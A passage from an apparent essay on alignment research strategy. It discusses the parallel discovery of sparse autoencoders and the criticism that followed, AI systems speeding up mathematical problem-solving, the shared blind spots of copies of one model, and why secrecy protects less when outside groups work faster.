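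In September 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders could find interpretable features in small language models. About three weeks later, a team at Anthropic reported similar results. The groups studied different models but were only partly independent. Anthropic researchers had discussed the general approach in a 2022 paper, and Lee Sharkey, a coauthor of the September paper, had published early results with two colleagues that December. The case is therefore closer to the completeness proofs for the do-calculus than to Solomonoff and Kolmogorov.

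Because both groups published, others took up the method quickly. By mid-2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had each extracted millions of features from a large commercial model. Criticism followed almost as fast. In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that a simpler technique detected harmful requests better, and they gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. That year, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points and found that, in one large example, only about 30% of the features matched.

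Two groups arriving at the same method was evidence that it was within reach, but did not show that it revealed the network's real concepts. The definitions of computability, by contrast, described the same object. Outsiders found important weaknesses in the method within about 18 months because they could run it themselves. Nobody outside MIRI could do this for the program it began in 2017.

### AI as a contender

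AI systems may now be competing with researchers to make discoveries. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 LessWrong post by djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. A small alignment team with access to such systems could try far more proofs than a team its size once could.

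People had already stated the problems on the list, but deconfusion often begins without a precise problem. Soares wrote in 2018 that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle", and that researchers did not yet know how to name the alignment problem. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), 25 Fields medalists, including Terence Tao, accepted that AI can solve major problems but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of mathematics, which is understanding.

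The distinction matters for alignment because people need to know whether a definition captures what they care about. AI could quickly prove that two definitions of a goal are equivalent, or find a case where they differ. Such a proof would not settle whether either definition describes the goals that make a system dangerous, just as the equivalence proofs of the 1930s did not convince Gödel that the definitions covered everything that can be calculated. The count of solved problems does not show that AI cannot supply an argument like Turing's, because it did not measure that ability.

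AI also adds fewer independent contenders than there are running copies. A thousand copies of one model have the same training and probably the same blind spots. Models from different companies are more independent, but they learn from much of the same text, including the same alignment papers. In the earlier example, copies that all favored one approach would find the answer faster if that approach could work, but would do little to reduce the 30% chance that it could not.

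Secrecy also offers less protection when outside groups work faster. If AI made each of four outside groups four times as fast, they would need 15 months on average, instead of five years, to find a result a closed team was withholding.
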